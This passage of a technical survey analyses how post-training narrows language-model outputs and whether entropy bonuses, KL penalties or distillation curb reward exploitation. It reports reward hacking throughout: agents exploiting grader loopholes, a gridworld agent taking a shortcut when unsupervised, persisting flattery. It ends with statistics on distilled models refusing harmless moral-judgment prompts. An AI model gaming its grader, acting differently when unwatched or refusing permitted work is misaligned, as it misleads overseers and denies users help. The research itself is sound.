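When η equals β, this is the ordinary tilt. When η is 1, an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in responses, again assuming a neutral reference policy. The method amounts to sampling from the ordinary trained policy at temperature η/β, applied to whole responses rather than single tokens.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with β = 0.1 and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised token temperatures. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between quality and variety on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. In mathematics tests on a related Mistral model, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, where 128 attempts allow the model to try different approaches, Soft Preference Learning scored 10% higher than DPO and 4%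 higher than DPO with a raised temperature.

Full proportionality is not always desirable. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used for the chat experiment, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably noise. They found that an η between β and 1 worked best. For aligned behavior, what the minority prefers also matters. If a fifth of raters reward flattery, a policy that represents them proportionally will flatter users a fifth of the time.

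The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for two equally good responses.

| Explanation | Prediction for two equally good responses | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow optimum | Equal rewards preserve the reference odds, but a small β magnifies any gap | Adjusted rewards or a larger β |
| Learning dynamics | The likelier response gains even if the rewards are equal | Rewards divided by frequency |
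| Typicality bias | The more typical response gains even with a perfect optimizer | Different preference data |
| Majority preference | The response most raters prefer takes nearly all the probability | A separate entropy term |

### Where models lose their variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Two lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example responses), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic grading. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Think learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources.

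The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks. They measured variety in wording and in meaning, logical disagreement between responses, and the effective number of different responses. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
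| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety before its training used any rewards or preferences. Explanations based on rewards can't account for this early loss, but a narrow set of examples can. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already collapsed, and recovered some of its variety. RL-Zero stayed varied but was much less accurate, answering only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

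The responses lost variety mainly in meaning. The effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while variety of wording held steady or rose. On creative writing, Think's score for variety of meaning dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, and its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who measured diversity by counting distinct phrases would have concluded that the model was becoming more diverse.

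Losing some of this variety was also desirable, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Another open model, OLMo-2, narrowed at different stages. Jang and colleagues asked it to choose options with stated probabilities and measured the mismatch between those probabilities and the model's own on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The two experiments measured different things, but supervised fine-tuning alone made the results substantially worse in both.

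Fine-tuning can also make a model too diverse, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt match and divided that by the rate for people. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and one below 1 means it is too diverse. They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen. On three public-opinion surveys, three of the four were too narrow, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored how similar two programs were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human responses brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them toward 1 on the programming problems, from above and below.

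Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's matching rate differs from the people's by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore get its width about right, but a model can get the width right without learning the distribution. If people split 70–30 on a question and the model splits 30–70, both have a matching rate of 0.58 and the ratio is exactly 1, even though the model favors the minority answer.

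### Why a higher temperature does not restore the variety

Training can create gaps between token logits that are far too large to correct by raising the temperature. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials. On some of their tasks, the logits of the top two tokens differed by more than 14 nats. A 14-nat gap becomes a 70–30 split only at a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the less likely token would still come up less than once in a thousand tries.

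A temperature of 17 would be useless even if the service allowed it, because it applies to every token in the vocabulary. A nonsense token 20 nats below the top one would get about 30% of the top token's weight, and tens of thousands of such tokens would take almost all the probability. Temperature shrinks every gap in log-probability by the same factor, so it can't shrink the gaps that training added without also shrinking those that keep the text grammatical and on topic. In one of the stories that Slocum and colleagues generated with DPO, even a temperature of 1.4 produced fragments of code and nonexistent words.

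A narrowed model often retains information about the wider distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities instead of picking an option, it gave the right split. On 100 survey questions, asking for the whole distribution of opinion in one response produced less than half the error of simulating 100 people one at a time. *Verbalized Sampling* uses the same ability to counter narrowing by prompting the model to state a distribution over responses.

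### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In the Olmo experiment, the base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and the Think model solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, both solved between 94% and 97%. Because of results like this, many researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find.

The usual test compares pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

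pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises that rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to 0.1% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 53% because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues reported such a crossover in 2025, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) links it to later findings of diversity collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found another with Qwen3-14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem.

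There are good reasons to expect crossovers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves during training gives it no success to reinforce. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), updates from other problems can sharpen the policy before training has reinforced a rare correct approach. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model in which problems share a set of strategies. Once the strategies specialize, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

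The best counterexample comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed as attempts increased, so the starting model might have solved some of those 33 with more attempts.

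Even where reinforcement learning only concentrates existing abilities, it does more than make the model's likely outputs more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling, which favors outputs that were already likely, gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. They then let the base model write the text but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4%. The combination also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%.

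The two sides partly disagree about where to draw the line between a rare ability and a missing one. A solution with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 256 attempts, so a model that learns to produce it reliably will seem to have gained a new ability.

An unwanted behavior that is rare in the base model can still become common if the reward favors it. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in its grader once in 10,000 responses. A test of 1,000 responses would miss this about 90% of the time, but a training run with a million responses would include it about 100 times. If exploiting the loophole earns one point more than other responses and β is 0.1, the ideal policy does it 69% of the time.

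Training against a behavior can likewise make it rare without removing it. If the base model flatters users in 10% of its responses to a certain kind of request, a one-point penalty with β = 0.1 lowers the rate under the optimal policy to about five in a million. Ordinary testing would probably find no flattery, but someone could still obtain it by sampling enough responses, or by selecting among them with a grader that scores flattery highly.

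## Whether an entropy bonus prevents reward exploitation

If training narrows a model onto responses that its grader overrates, an obvious remedy is to reward the model for staying varied. An entropy bonus does this by adding a multiple η of the policy's entropy to the training objective:

E_π[r(x,y)] + η H(π)

The argument that such a bonus prevents exploitation has three premises:

1. Exploitation needs probability to pile up on a few overrated responses.
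2. The bonus stops it from piling up.
3. The probability that the bonus spreads goes to acceptable responses.

All three are doubtful, and the last one fails most clearly.

### Problems with the argument

A policy can exploit a grader without concentrating on a few responses, because the grader can overrate a whole style of response. A policy that chooses evenly among a million flattering answers has an entropy of 13.8 nats, twice that of a policy that chooses evenly among a thousand candid ones. If the grader scores both kinds of answer equally, an entropy bonus favors the flattering policy.

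The bonus also has to be large to keep probability from concentrating on the highest-reward responses. Under the optimal policy, if one response's reward is Δ higher than another's, the odds favor it by exp(Δ/η) to one. The flawed grader in the four-response example scores D, the report with invented figures, 3 points above A, an honest criticism. Keeping the odds of D over A to ten to one requires an η of about 1.3. The experiments below use values between 0.0001 and 0.5, although their reward scales differ.

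As for where the probability goes, the previous section showed that a KL penalty is itself an entropy bonus plus a term that favors text the reference policy finds likely. A pure entropy bonus has no such term. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the resulting optimum:

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/η) / Z

The reference policy does not appear in this formula, so a fluent answer and a string of random characters get the same probability if the grader gives them the same score. The table compares the two optima for the four responses.

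| Training term | D (overrated) | A and B (good) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 5% | 80% | 1.14 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 45% | 36% | 1.28 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 18% | 63% | 1.33 |
| KL penalty, β → ∞ | 5% | 80% | 1.14 |
| Entropy bonus, η = 1 | 81% | 8% | 0.67 |
| Entropy bonus, η = 2 | 55% | 25% | 1.17 |
| Entropy bonus, η → ∞ | 25% | 50% | 1.39 |

A strong enough KL penalty returns the policy to its original distribution. With an entropy bonus, the probability of response D never falls below 25%, five times its original value, and the probability of the good responses never exceeds 50%.

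The example favors the bonus because half of the possible responses are good. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Suppose one in 10⁵⁰ makes sense, and the grader scores every sensible string 10 points above every nonsensical one. The ideal policy then produces mostly nonsense unless η is below about 0.087.

The same counting could affect refusals. Suppose a model can refuse a harmful request in only one way, which scores 1, and can comply in 1,000 ways, which score 0. The ideal policy mostly complies once η exceeds 0.145. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

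Real training doesn't reach these optima. It starts at the reference policy and takes a limited number of small steps, which keeps the model near plausible text for a while. Experiments are needed to show whether this is enough protection against reward exploitation.

### Summarization with and without a reference policy

Çağatan and Akgün trained three open Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. One set of runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, and the other used an entropy bonus with six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. They divided the bonus by the length of the summary so that the model couldn't increase it just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and the win rate is how often it preferred the model's version.

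The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Model | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Exploitation at 10⁻⁶; stable at 10⁻⁷, with a better win rate than before training | Works well |
| 2.8B | Exploitation at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸; no run beat the starting model | Stable and effective |
| 6.9B | Exploitation at 10⁻⁶; stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable, with a small divergence |

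The entropy bonus does not explain the 1B model's success at the lower learning rate, since a run without the bonus did about as well. The 2.8B model failed with all six bonus coefficients, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy term's lack of a restoring force. Suppose an ordinary 50-token summary has a log-probability of −40 under the current policy and −45 under the reference policy, while a garbled one of the same length has −150 and −250. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.25 points from the ordinary summary's reward and 5 from the garbled one's. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.1, averaged over tokens, adds 0.08 points to the ordinary summary's reward and 0.30 to the garbled one's. The KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly as it drifts into strange text,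 but the entropy bonus does not pull it back at all. In the experiments, successive versions of the policy moved increasingly far apart under the bonus. For the 2.8B model, this continued even when the limit on each update was tightened to a two-thousandth of its usual value.

Entropy also rose in the runs that ended in exploitation and fell in the stable ones, the opposite of what the argument for a bonus predicts. But this correlation doesn't show whether the rise in entropy caused the exploitation. A model that is failing for some other reason might become more random as a result.

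The researchers also reversed the sign of the entropy term so that it rewarded low entropy, changing nothing else. The 1B model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶, where every positive bonus had failed, and with a coefficient of 0.05 its win rate was competitive with that of the KL penalty. The bonus therefore probably contributed to the failure in that model. The 2.8B model still failed at every setting with the sign reversed, which suggests that the missing reference policy matters more than whether training broadens or sharpens the distribution.

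The evidence is limited to one task and one old family of models. Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so chance could explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The coefficients of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty are also not directly comparable, because only the bonus is divided by length. For a 50-token summary, the largest bonus coefficient comes to 0.01 per nat of the whole response's entropy, a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. A bonus as strong as the penalty might have behaved differently, though the formula for its optimum gives little reason to expect better summaries.

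Training can sometimes work without a reference policy if something else keeps the model near sensible text. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a popular method that trains on fixed pairs of responses, can be derived from the entropy-bonus objective by adding adjustments for length and margin. SimPO often works well, probably because the pairs are ordinary text and the model never has to learn from its own strange outputs. But on the 1B model, it led to exploitation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and worked well only at a lower rate.

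### Exploits in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested an entropy bonus on agents that move around small maps drawn in text, a different setting from short summaries scored by a learned reward model. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one game, Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, which is meant to make it complete laps. The models instead learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned about 22 points, while a hidden score for real progress ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both scores.

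An entropy coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits unchanged. A coefficient of 0.1 made the models produce incoherent text and lose many points. Neither value was useful, but two values are too few to rule out a useful setting between them.

More exploration could have helped in principle, since laps score higher than the exploit even under the flawed reward. But an entropy bonus adds randomness one token at a time, and a lap takes a long run of consistent moves. If a lap needed eight moves in a row, and the model made each one 5% of the time, it would happen about four times in 100 billion attempts. Doubling the chance of every move raises that to one in 100 million, which is still far too rare to come up in training.

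All these runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and it didn't prevent the exploits either. Stepping back and forth uses ordinary, valid moves, so the reference policy probably assigns it enough probability that a weak penalty doesn't prevent it.

### Large vocabularies and long responses

In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (October 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues examine why entropy bonuses are so hard to tune. They point out that Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 tokens to choose from at each step, and that on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. The entropy formula attaches a factor of 1 + log π to each token, where π is the token's probability, and this factor is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens. A bonus therefore pushes the model, at every step, toward a huge number of tokens that make no sense in context.

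This argument somewhat overstates the pressure, because the update also depends on how probable each token already is, which makes it smaller for very rare tokens. Longer outputs are more likely to contain a nonsensical token. If a bonus raises the chance of one to 1 in 10,000 at each position, a 50-token summary has a 0.5% chance of containing one, and an 8,000-token chain of reasoning has a 55% chance. The model also has to build everything after that token on it.

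The best evidence is a comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it scored 57.9% after training without an entropy bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with a bonus over only the likely tokens. Limiting the bonus to likely tokens thus avoided the drop but hardly improved on training without a bonus. The size of the drop is uncertain because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the researchers trained with only one seed.

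*TRE* (2026) found a similar effect of length. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, a coefficient of 0.0001 improved results when responses were limited to 32 tokens, but not when the limit was 512. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same difficulty in a search agent, whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

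### Exploration also finds exploits

A model can't learn to exploit a loophole until it happens to find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacks as discoveries that an agent can make through a badly designed score or a bug in the environment. Anything that makes a model try more things makes such discoveries more likely. Suppose a loophole comes up once in a million responses. A training run with 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of finding it. If an entropy bonus makes the behavior a hundred times as common, the run is almost certain to find it, and the reward then makes the behavior even more common.

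Çağatan and Zhao saw something similar in another of their games, where the model loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. They added a prompt to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, found the shortcut, and settled on the same unsafe policy as before.

Exploration helps when a model starts out exploiting the reward and hasn't yet found the better behavior. *SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and found that it earned high rewards by copying the original query word for word. Adding a penalty for exact copies forced the model to try real rewrites. But this penalty targets one known exploit, whereas an entropy bonus spreads probability without regard to which responses are exploits.

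### What entropy controls do achieve

Much of the interest in entropy comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answer and developers want to limit the narrowing described in the previous section. If the program grades accurately, what the model discovers and learns to repeat is likely to be good, so broader exploration is much less risky.

Even in this setting, the evidence for a plain entropy bonus is mixed. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without one. More selective methods have done better.

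*Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started each response at a temperature of 1.2 and lowered it as the response went on, to 0.1 for small models and 0.8 for a larger one. Early tokens often determine the whole approach, while randomness in later ones mostly introduces mistakes. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this gave a higher chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts than any fixed temperature tested. Entropy also no longer fell steadily from the start of training.

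Another method rewards variety in strategy. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding the Rare* that two solutions to a quadratic equation can differ in many tokens but both use the quadratic formula, while factoring is a different strategy. They had a larger model group the solutions to each problem by strategy, and gave more weight to correct solutions from small groups. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, the average success rate over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts rose to 16.0%, compared with 11.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 13.1% before any reinforcement learning. Incorrect solutions got no credit for being unusual, so the method depends on the answer checker. If a flawed checker accepted exploits, the method would give rare ones the same extra weight.

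Hu, Zhang and colleagues took a third approach in their October analysis. During training, they added a random seed number to half of the prompts. They rewarded the model for being confident on those prompts and kept a smaller entropy bonus on the ordinary ones. Different seeds led to different lines of reasoning, and the score on AIME 2024 rose to 62.1%, from 57.9% without the method. The model explored better even though the entropy of its token distribution fell faster than in ordinary training.

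### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is the most popular safeguard of this kind, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with wealth or stock-market losses.

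In that case, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very occasionally producing a response that the proxy vastly overrates. Suppose a policy produces responses with a reward above t with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by about 10 points or more. The table shows the divergence when such responses originally had probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when they had probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

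| Reward threshold t | New probability | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, more extreme exploits require less KL divergence from the reference policy. The last policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true reward is about the same, but its proxy reward is far higher. With a light tail, the required divergence stays near 10 nats.

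Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples where it fails, the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward, but it is noisy for average responses and exact for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then mostly picks average responses with errors that inflate their scores.

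Their experiments suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for the reward models they tested. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so worse sequences could still exist.

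Bounding the reward prevents this kind of failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the average reward by at most 0.1. But ordinary exploitation can still occur when rewards are bounded or light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a decline in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think probably comes from errors that depend on the true reward.

### Alternatives to the KL penalty

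One response to the heavy-tail problem is a penalty that grows faster when a rare response becomes common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^α

At α = 2, this is equivalent to the chi-squared penalty described earlier for best-of-n. Its values for the three heavy-tailed policies in the table are 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so more extreme exploits now receive a larger penalty.

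They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, as long as the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Under the same condition, the gain from best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. But limiting the proxy reward doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average true reward of responses scoring above a cutoff returns to its original value as the cutoff rises.

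Other methods focus less on how far the policy moves from its starting point and more on keeping it where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) estimates which responses resemble the reward model's training data and discourages the rest. With this method, the policy could move further without exploiting the reward model than it could with a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, because they found that the reward model tends to be more accurate for such policies. This gave higher win rates than a KL penalty and stopped a model from fooling an AI judge on mathematics problems.

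*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why none of these terms can be a complete solution. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. Gradient regularization uses only the grader's scores and how they respond to the model's parameters. If the grader accepts both correct responses and exploits, swapping which are correct and which are exploits would leave all of these quantities unchanged. An entropy bonus has the same limitation because it depends only on the policy's probabilities. A KL penalty also uses the reference policy, which helps to the extent that the original model already preferred correct responses to exploits.

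## Distillation as a way to narrow or widen a model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small model that behaves like a large one but is cheaper to run. The teacher can also be the student's own starting model with its outputs sharpened, for example by a low temperature or best-of-n. The student then learns to give the sharpened responses from a single sample, which saves computation but makes the sharpening hard to undo.

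### Four forms of distillation

- Training on teacher samples means that the teacher writes responses and the student learns to make them more likely. It needs only text, so it works with commercial models that hide their probabilities.
- Matching teacher probabilities means that the student copies the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position in a text. A single position can then teach a 60–40 split that would otherwise take many samples to learn.
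- On-policy distillation means that the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them, token by token. The student therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes.
- Training on best-of-n winners means that the student learns from the responses that best-of-n selects.

When a student learns from a teacher's samples, the teacher's sampling settings affect the width of the student's output distribution. In the four-response example, a student trained on enough responses drawn at T = 0.5 would reproduce the T = 0.5 probabilities even when sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1.

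### Forward and reverse KL

Most distillation methods minimize a KL divergence, and the result can depend on its direction. If p is the teacher and q is the student, the two options are

forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Forward KL averages over the teacher's responses, so it becomes very large if the student almost never gives a response that the teacher gives often. Reverse KL averages over the student's responses, so, like the KL penalty, it increases only a little when the student leaves a response out. Training on teacher samples minimizes forward KL, because the loss −Σ p log q equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student.

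Suppose a teacher refuses a borderline request 60% of the time and answers it fully 40% of the time. On a helpfulness scale, its refusals score around 2 and its full answers around 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The student is too simple to reproduce both peaks, so its scores must follow a single bell curve.

| Best student under | Mean | Standard deviation | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
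|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Reverse KL | 2.0 | 0.5 | 28 | 0.5 |

Forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the gap between them, so 38% of its responses are half-answers (scores from 3.5 to 6.5), compared with about 1 in 740 of the teacher's. Reverse KL concentrates the student on the larger peak, so it always refuses. Neither direction is safer in general. If the teacher answered 60% of the time instead, the best student under reverse KL would always answer.

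A real student's output distribution can have many peaks, and a student that could copy its teacher exactly would reach zero on both measures. The direction therefore matters only where the student falls short of the teacher. Similarly, GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee variety.

*BOND* (2024), a method for distilling best-of-n, combines forward and reverse KL in a weighted average called the Jeffreys divergence. Forward KL alone can spread the student too widely, and reverse KL alone can collapse its entropy. In the paper's experiments, the combination produced better-aligned policies.

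### Making best-of-n permanent

A student that learns perfectly from best-of-n winners reproduces the best-of-n distribution. Huang and colleagues applied this with likelihood as the score, training models on their own most probable responses, and accuracy rose without extra sampling at inference.

The effect compounds if a developer then applies best-of-n to the student. If an ordinary response scores below some level with probability F, a best-of-4 response does so with probability F⁴, and the best of four such responses does so with probability F¹⁶. Best-of-4 on a best-of-4 student is therefore equivalent to best-of-16 on the original model. The harm bound also rises, from 4 to 16 times the original rate. A developer who counts only the latest round of best-of-n will underestimate the total optimization.

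The student also inherits any flaw in the score. With the flawed grader from the four-response example, a best-of-16 student would give a good response only 3% of the time. The developer can fix the problem before distillation by lowering n or replacing the grader, but afterward the bad responses are the model's most likely ones. Sampling the student at T = 2 would raise the share of good responses only to about 14%, and no temperature could raise it above 50%. If the student had instead learned from responses drawn at T = 0.5, sampling it at T = 2 would restore the original distribution exactly, because each response in this example is a single choice.

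Selecting for one quality can also let another get worse. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a question about demographic groups calls for treating them differently. A teacher model received the correct verdicts and wrote explanations for the student to imitate. The student's verdicts became more accurate, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In one illustration, a student correctly judges that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic teacher of religion, but justifies this by claiming that Catholics have superior morals. Further training on safer explanations cut the number of such cases by 72.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, the researchers drew the cases to repair from their test prompts, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

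### Distilling the power distribution

Sampling from the power distribution, which favors whole responses that are already likely under the model, normally takes a lot of computation for every question. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training the model in advance can replace most of this computation.

In this method, a student model generates 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block, and these scores are used to weight each candidate by how closely it matches the power distribution with α = 4. When the weights become too uneven, the program replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. The student then trains on its complete answers in proportion to their weights. The method needs questions but no correct answers or reward model.

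The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two mathematics tests. The ordinary method trains the student to match the frozen model's next-token probabilities at T = 0.25.

| Training | MATH500, T = 1 | MATH500, T = 0.25 | GSM8K, T = 1 | GSM8K, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 62.3 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
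| Power distillation | 73.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 91.1 |

Ordinary distillation gave the student part of the benefit of a low temperature and nothing more. Power distillation gained 8.4 points on MATH500 even when both models used the low temperature, so it taught the student more than token-by-token sharpening. On a slightly larger set of problems, the student achieved 94% of the gain that the original model got from a 16-candidate sampler, using a single answer per problem. Running the sampler on the student added only 1.6 points.

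After this sharpening, the student could still find other solutions, at least over a few attempts. At T = 1, the share of MATH500 problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 82.0% to 88.5%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an easy model to show gains on, because its scores improve even after training with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 3 points on each test, and larger on Qwen3-8B-Base, at 12.8 points on MATH500 and 17.1 on GSM8K.

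The researchers also measured how much sharper the student had become by fitting a line to its next-token log-probabilities against those of the original model. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 2 means that the student behaves like the original model at T = 0.5. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student and the 7B model as the teacher, the slope was 2.02 after power distillation and 1.14 after ordinary distillation. The 2.02 was measured on text the student had written, and the slope fell to 1.21 on text written by the original model. The student had therefore not become uniformly sharper, and raising its temperature would not simply reverse the training.

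Some models have little to gain from more sharpening. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.6 points on MATH500. For this model, power distillation worked best with an added forward KL term that kept the student close to the frozen model's next-token probabilities at T = 0.25. Without that term, the score fell by 4.75 points. The term is meant to stop probability from concentrating on one answer, which was a problem for models that already gave little variety.

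Like all sharpening by likelihood, the method relies on a model's likely responses being good, so a model that usually flatters would learn to flatter more. The tests covered mathematics and programming, where the most common mistakes are at least easy to detect.

### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Refusals are a harder test, because a student can lose its earlier safety training while learning a teacher's skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared released reasoning models with chat models without reasoning training. In one test, models judged whether an action was morally wrong, a question they have no reason to refuse. The chat models refused 0.52% of these prompts, and the distilled models refused 32.00%. The rate was 15.77% after reinforcement learning and 82.73% after supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning.

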